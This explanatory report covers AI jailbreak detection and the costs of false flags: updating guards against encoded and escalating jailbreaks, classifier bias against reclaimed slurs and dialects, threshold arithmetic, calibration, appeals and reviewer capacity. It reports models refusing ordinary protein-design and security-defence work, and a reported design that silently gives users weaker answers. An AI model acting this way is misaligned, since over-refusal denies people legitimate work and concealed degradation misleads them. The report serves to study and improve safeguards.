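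Retraining with one observed example per strategy reduced the average success rate of the same strategies by 99.6%. On unseen variants, the reduction was 93.6%. One variant replaced letter shifts and character codes with Morse code, and another combined gradual escalation with Base64 or numbers in place of letters. The reduction on unseen variants is large, but it left 6.4% of the original success rate, about 16 times the 0.4% left for the observed strategies. The published averages combine all six strategies, so they don't show how well the guard handled the new encodings.

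The imitations made retraining much more effective. When the team retrained the guard on only the observed examples, repeated to match the size of the full collection, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over familiar and unseen variants. With all the imitations, the rate was about 1.3%. Using a larger language model to write the imitations reduced the rate further, though not with every increase in size.

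The team also tried faster kinds of update, such as having a language model write text patterns that match the attack. After one example per strategy, these patterns reduced the success of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but they did much worse than the retrained guard on unseen variants. Patterns could serve as a temporary fix during retraining.

All five methods that Peng and colleagues tested increased refusals of harmless WildChat prompts. The increase was smallest with the retrained guard, partly because the team adjusted its threshold to keep the original refusal rate. This result is encouraging but probably too favourable. The guard had trained on other WildChat prompts, which the team acknowledges may have helped. The makers of WildChat had also filtered out inappropriate content, so the test contained few of the harmless prompts that a new rule against jailbreaks would most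 likely catch.

After a wave of spoilers written backwards, a film forum could generate 1,000 imitations and retrain its classifier the same day. If the harmless training examples were all ordinary messages, the updated classifier might block every member who writes backwards for fun. The forum should therefore pair the imitations with harmless reversed messages and measure false positives on both ordinary and reversed messages before releasing the update.

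Updating also depends on noticing the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can identify harmful replies after sending them. Their benchmark counts examples, not the hours between the first success and the fix, when people can keep using the method. Peng and colleagues consider this delay acceptable when each failure does little harm, but not when one answer could cause a disaster. People who know how the updates work might also design attacks that the imitations don't cover.

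Retraining a whole guard model can change its verdicts on unrelated texts, so developers have to repeat all their tests. Separate classifier heads avoid this because adding one doesn't change the others. *SingGuard-NSFA* reports that going from 5 heads to 50,000 added only about 9 milliseconds per request. But the system flags a request if any head does, so false positives accumulate as heads are added.

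## What wrong flags cost, and how to set thresholds and responses

Every defence described so far flags some harmless text, and each added detector increases the number of false flags. These mistakes mostly affect people whose ordinary language or work resembles what a classifier has learned to block. An operator who sets a threshold is deciding how many of these mistakes to accept in order to prevent some harm.

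### Language that classifiers misjudge

Some communities have reclaimed slurs once aimed at them and now use those words in friendship or pride. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether software can tell this use from abuse. They gave 300 social media posts to four moderation models, four general language models and Perspective API, an older toxicity scorer that its makers are retiring. Each post contained one of three slurs, against Black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the targeted community had judged each post, and the majority considered the slur reclaimed in about 59% of the posts.

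Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs. For the slur against Black people, it was negative for nearly every system. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. Its developers built it to check requests to AI assistants, so public posts are a harsh test, but a platform that adopted it would silence all such speech. Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of two of the slurs at high rates, even though its policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people, which friendly use doesn't do.

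Part of the disagreement comes from the labels, which Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected from 21 community members. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women. Even a good classifier would score poorly against a majority vote among people who agree this little. A post also rarely shows who wrote it. For two of the three slurs, Perspective API came closer to what the annotators would report if the author were an outsider.

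Clarifying the policy has a limited benefit. When Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is allowed, the model's average estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for abusive ones. Much of the effect was the same as raising the threshold, which also lets more real abuse through.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that harm detectors also disproportionately flag African American English, even when the text never mentions race. One likely cause is that the dialect makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections.

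Unbalanced training data can also make a classifier flag a harmless phrase. An early version of OpenAI's moderation classifier scored "black women." as hateful with high confidence. It could also misjudge "all immigrants.", probably because 17 of the 21 training examples with that phrase were hateful. Markov and colleagues added 69,000 sentences that attach the same insults to people and to objects such as a black blanket, so that the classifier would not flag a sentence for the insult or the group alone. For hate, a summary measure of precision across all levels of recall rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

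Their policy also exempts medical and sex-education material, and hateful language quoted for comment. A classifier learns such exemptions from examples, so a service for teenagers' health questions should test the exemptions on its own messages. Fiction should be tested too, because Corll's conversation scorer wrongly flagged some role-play and stories with authority figures.

Newer models don't always make fewer wrong refusals. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured wrong refusals when a prompt gives the model a persona from a particular social group. Later Llama and Qwen models refused less often than their predecessors, but Gemma 2 models refused more often than the first Gemma models, and one Gemma 2 version had a refusal rate of 13.18% on a task about offensiveness.

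### Legitimate work that resembles misuse

Biologists and security staff have to discuss the things that safeguards are meant to block. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions with nearly the same wording: one about an ordinary human protein, one about a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one about a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. In May 2026 they gave each prompt five times to 19 models, which refused 20.0% of the harmless versions on average.

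| Model | Refused, harmless protein | Refused, highest-risk protein |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Opus 4.7 refused harmless tasks more than twice as often as Opus 4.5, whose refusal rate on the riskiest tasks could not go any higher. Grok 4.20 was best at distinguishing harmless tasks from the riskiest ones. Mistral Large 3 has an excellent false positive rate only because it refuses almost nothing. It accepted nearly all of 15 extra prompts written to deserve refusal.

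The right-hand column only approximates recall, because the highest-risk tasks also had a plausible research purpose, so some of those refusals may be mistakes too. The figures describe each company's whole service. The same kind of reason appeared in 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals, which Weidener and colleagues interpret as a sign of a filter with a few standard messages.

Later models also show the problem. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports an experiment in which models were asked to screen biological sequences for danger, which is itself a safety task. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 57 of 100 stand-ins for toxins and 37 of 100 harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, declined none.

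Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 real prompts from a computer security competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting vague answers without usable detail as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests to make a system harder to attack. They also refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

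Stating a legitimate purpose made refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students mentioned their authorised role and 11.6% of the others. Students may have mentioned it mostly with riskier requests, so Campbell and colleagues removed the statement from those prompts, and refusals fell to 13.7%. The statement itself therefore accounts for most of the gap. A model can't verify such a claim, and people trying to get past safeguards often make it too.

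Models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless borderline ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.836 between the two refusal rates. Wrong refusals were most common on prompts about hate and discrimination (16.3%) and sensitive history and politics (13.3%), and rare on prompts about illegal activities (3.3%).

The correlation doesn't always hold. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, the trigger rate of Anthropic's safety classifiers on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5% with that model, while measures of robustness changed little.

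### The threshold as a comparison of costs

Let p be the probability that a text is harmful, C_wrong the cost of flagging a harmless text and C_miss the cost of missing a harmful one. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_wrong, because the text is harmless with probability 1 − p. Letting it through has an expected cost of p · C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

p · C_miss > (1 − p) · C_wrong

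which rearranges to

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

Suppose a forum considers hiding a harmless message four times as bad as leaving a mild insult visible. The threshold for hiding a message is then 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

Suppose that wrongly refusing a request as seeking help with a mass-casualty weapon costs a scientist $10 in lost time, and that one harmful answer in a million leads to an attack that does $10 billion of damage. The expected cost of a miss is then $10,000, so refusing is cheaper whenever the probability that a request is harmful exceeds 10/10,010, or about 0.1%. About 999 of every 1,000 refusals near that threshold would be wrong.

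The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. If one harmful answer in 100 million leads to an attack, C_miss falls to $100 and the threshold rises to 9%. Wrong refusals also cost some people much more than others. A refusal might cost a hospital's security team $1,000 in the middle of an attack, which would also put the threshold at about 9% with the original C_miss. The formula can't determine these values, but operators have to write down their assumptions to use it.

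Anthropic used similar reasoning for Fable 5, one of its most capable models. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company knowingly accepted many false positives among biologists because misuse could be catastrophic. According to Anthropic's system card for the successor, Fable 5.1, the company also chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity in that model, and its classifiers still block some harmless uses, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch.

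### Calibration on ordinary traffic

The formula requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that 30% of the texts that score 0.3 are harmful. Raw classifier scores are rarely calibrated, partly because harmful text makes up a far larger share of training data than of real traffic.

Suppose half of the training examples were harmful, but only 1 message in 1,000 is harmful in use. A score of 0.8 means the odds of harm are 4 to 1 in the training data. In use, those odds shrink by a factor of 999, to about 0.004, so the probability of harm is about 0.4%. If the forum acted on messages with a raw score of exactly 0.8, it would be wrong about 249 times out of 250.

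This correction assumes that harmful texts look the same in training and in use, and that harmless texts do too. But Markov and colleagues found that texts in their production traffic were much longer than those in public collections. An operator should therefore label a sample of its own traffic, group the texts into bands by score, and replace the scores in each band with the share of its texts that reviewers find harmful. A random sample would contain too few harmful texts, so reviewers should label more of the high-scoring ones and then weight the results to match how often each score occurs in the traffic.

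Setting thresholds on WildChat, as Anthropic does, limits the total number of wrong refusals but doesn't turn scores into probabilities.

### What an average hides

*Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's report, says that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests in the company's own test. The same model refused 32.9% of RefusalBench's harmless protein tasks, about 140 times the rate. Both figures can be right because few people ask for protein designs. The average therefore describes a typical user's experience but gives a biologist almost no idea of how often the model will refuse harmless work.

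The same can happen with a language or dialect. Suppose a group sends 2% of a service's million daily conversations, all of them harmless, and the system wrongly flags 1% of that group's conversations, compared with a rate of 0.03% for everyone else.

| | Harmless conversations | Wrong flags | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 20,000 | 200 | 1% |
| Everyone else | 980,000 | 294 | 0.03% |
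| Total | 1,000,000 | 494 | 0.05% |

Although the total number of wrong flags looks low, 2% of the conversations receive 40% of them. Someone in the group that has these conversations who talks to the assistant every day would expect three or four wrong flags a year.

Checking that a classifier's false-positive rate is low takes more data than many teams collect. If the classifier flags none of n harmless texts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true false-positive rate is about 3/n. Confirming a rate of at most 0.05% for one language takes about 6,000 harmless texts in that language, even if none are flagged. With 300 texts, a team could only rule out rates above about 1%.

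Most services don't know their users' ethnicity or sexuality, and guessing them from messages would create a new privacy problem. Test collections avoid the need to guess. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) describes one built from real statements that contain reclaimed slurs. The researchers turned each statement into a template and inserted different slurs, which isolates the effect of a single word.

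Such tests also need the refusal rate for the same prompts in plain text as a baseline. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that a 99% refusal rate on encoded harmless prompts is catastrophic if the model refuses 10% of them in plain text, since the encoding then causes most of the refusals, but unremarkable if it refuses 95% of them in plain text.

### Responses short of blocking

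The cost of a wrong flag depends on what the flag triggers. If a response costs an innocent person c and prevents a share e of the harm, it is better than doing nothing when

p > c / (c + e · C_miss)

In the forum example, hiding a harmless message does 4 units of harm and leaving an insult visible does 1. Suppose that asking members "Are you sure you want to post this?" does 0.2 units of harm when the message is harmless and stops 30% of insults. Asking is then better than doing nothing if the probability that the message is an insult is above 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3), or 0.4. Hiding the message is best only above about 0.84, slightly higher than before, because the forum now has a milder alternative. The forum can leave messages below 0.4 alone, ask about those in between and hide the rest.

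| Response | Cost to a wrongly flagged person | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Closer check by a second model | Usually a short wait | Can share the first model's mistakes |
| Warning before posting | A moment's irritation | A determined person ignores it |
| Delay before publishing | Minutes or hours | Disrupts live conversation |
| Weaker model answers instead | A less useful answer | May still give some harmful help |
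| Human review | A longer wait, and a stranger reads the text | Reviewers are few |
| Block | The whole answer or post | Every mistake has its full cost |

A warning suits mild abuse, because many people write insults in anger and few plan them. It would be pointless against someone seeking help with a weapon. In that case, the natural first step is a closer check by a second model, followed by a block if that model agrees with the flag.

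Anthropic mostly uses the fourth response for Fable 5. When a classifier flags a request in biology or offensive security, a less capable Claude model can usually answer it, and the user sees a notice. This makes a wrong flag less harmful, which partly justifies the low threshold. But a researcher who pays for the stronger model still doesn't get its answer, and in an automated pipeline the weaker answer may spoil every later step.

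Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company also weighs what it knows about the account, and thezvi describes a programme in which security professionals can apply for an exemption. Verifying users outside the conversation is a better response to Campbell and colleagues' finding than relying on what users tell the model.

One possible response to a flag is to give a less effective answer without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had designed Fable 5 to do this for certain requests about AI research. The company expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Concealment makes it harder for an evader to notice the safeguard and try again. But it also has serious defects, because the safeguard will sometimes flag innocent users, who may rely on a poor answer, don't know to appeal and never appear in the error statistics.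 Anthropic's help page for Opus 5 now lists such research among the subjects that can cause a fallback or a block.

### Explanations and appeals

A useful explanation helps an honest person see what to change. The forum could write, "This message seems to reveal who the murderer is. You can add a spoiler warning or ask a moderator to look." The category and the next step are usually enough. The notice shouldn't add that the message scored 0.83 against a threshold of 0.80, because a person could then reword it and watch the score fall. It also shouldn't reveal which detector fired, since an evader would then know which one to try to get around.

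If the user didn't write the flagged text, the explanation should identify its source. Anthropic's classifiers for Opus 5 check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. A user who doesn't know that an uploaded file caused the flag could keep rewording the question without success.

Appeals correct individual mistakes but are a poor measure of the error rate. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 300 authors appeal and 150 succeed. The share of wrong removals could be anywhere from 1.5% to nearly 100%, because most people with a good case may never have appealed. The platform still needs to review a random sample of its removals to estimate the error rate. It should also add successful appeals to the training data and check whether they cluster in one language or subject.

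European law now requires platforms to do much of this. Under Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act, all but the smallest services must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break those indicators down by official EU language, which can reveal differences between languages that an average would hide, but not differences between dialects. Article 17 entitles users to a statement of reasons, including whether software was involved. Article 20 gives them at least six months to complain free of charge and forbids platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone. Articles 17 and 20 apply to services that store or spread users' content, so they fit a forum better than an assistant that refuses a private request.

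In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act gives users a right to complain when a service removes their content. The regulator, Ofcom, sets no maximum error rate in its codes on illegal content. For software that matches images against known child abuse material, Ofcom calls for an appropriate balance between precision and recall, and for people to review a suitable share of the matches. When an appeal succeeds, the service should restore the content and, where possible, prevent its software from removing that content again.

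### Five hundred reviews a day

Reviewer capacity limits the number of flags more strictly than any formula for weighing wrong flags against missed violations. Suppose an AI service has a million conversations a day and its reviewers can check 500 flags. For them to check every flag, the false positive rate can be at most 0.05%, and even that would leave no capacity for correct flags.

Correct flags use capacity too. If 1 in 10,000 of a day's 1 million conversations is harmful, a classifier with 80% recall correctly flags 80 of the 100 harmful ones. With capacity for 500 flags a day, that leaves room for 420 wrong flags among the 999,900 harmless conversations. The classifier can therefore wrongly flag at most 0.042% of harmless conversations, and at that limit 16% of its flags are correct. These rates are per conversation, so a system that checks every message has to meet them over the whole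 conversation. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were harmful, the 800 correct flags alone would exceed the capacity.

Now the service adds three detectors, one each for encoded text, slow escalation and activity across accounts. A separate team tunes each one to the same 0.042% limit and reports staying within it. The table assumes that the detectors never flag the same harmless conversation, that together they find up to 95 of the 100 harmful ones, and that reviewers pick flags at random.

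| Detectors | Harmful conversations flagged | Wrong flags | Share of flags reviewed | Harmful conversations reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 420 | 100% | 80 |
| 2 | 86 | 840 | 54% | 46 |
| 3 | 91 | 1,260 | 37% | 34 |
| 4 | 95 | 1,680 | 28% | 27 |

Recall rises from 80% to 95%, but reviewers reach only a third as many harmful conversations as before. If the service blocked flagged conversations automatically instead of sending them to reviewers, it would wrongly block four times as many people. Both effects would be smaller if the detectors' flags overlapped, but real detectors overlap only partly. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the assistant refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts without any safeguard, and between 8% and 39% with a single safeguard, depending on which one. It refused 56% of the prompts under at least one of the six safeguards, and 88% in a harder set.

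The four detectors therefore need to share one allowance of wrong flags. The service could give each a quarter, or about 105, but an equal split wastes capacity if one detector finds far more harm per flag than the others. The service would do better to convert all the scores to calibrated probabilities, multiply each by the severity of the harm, and send the 500 highest results to the reviewers. A new detector then helps only if some of its flags are serious or probable enough to displace existing ones.
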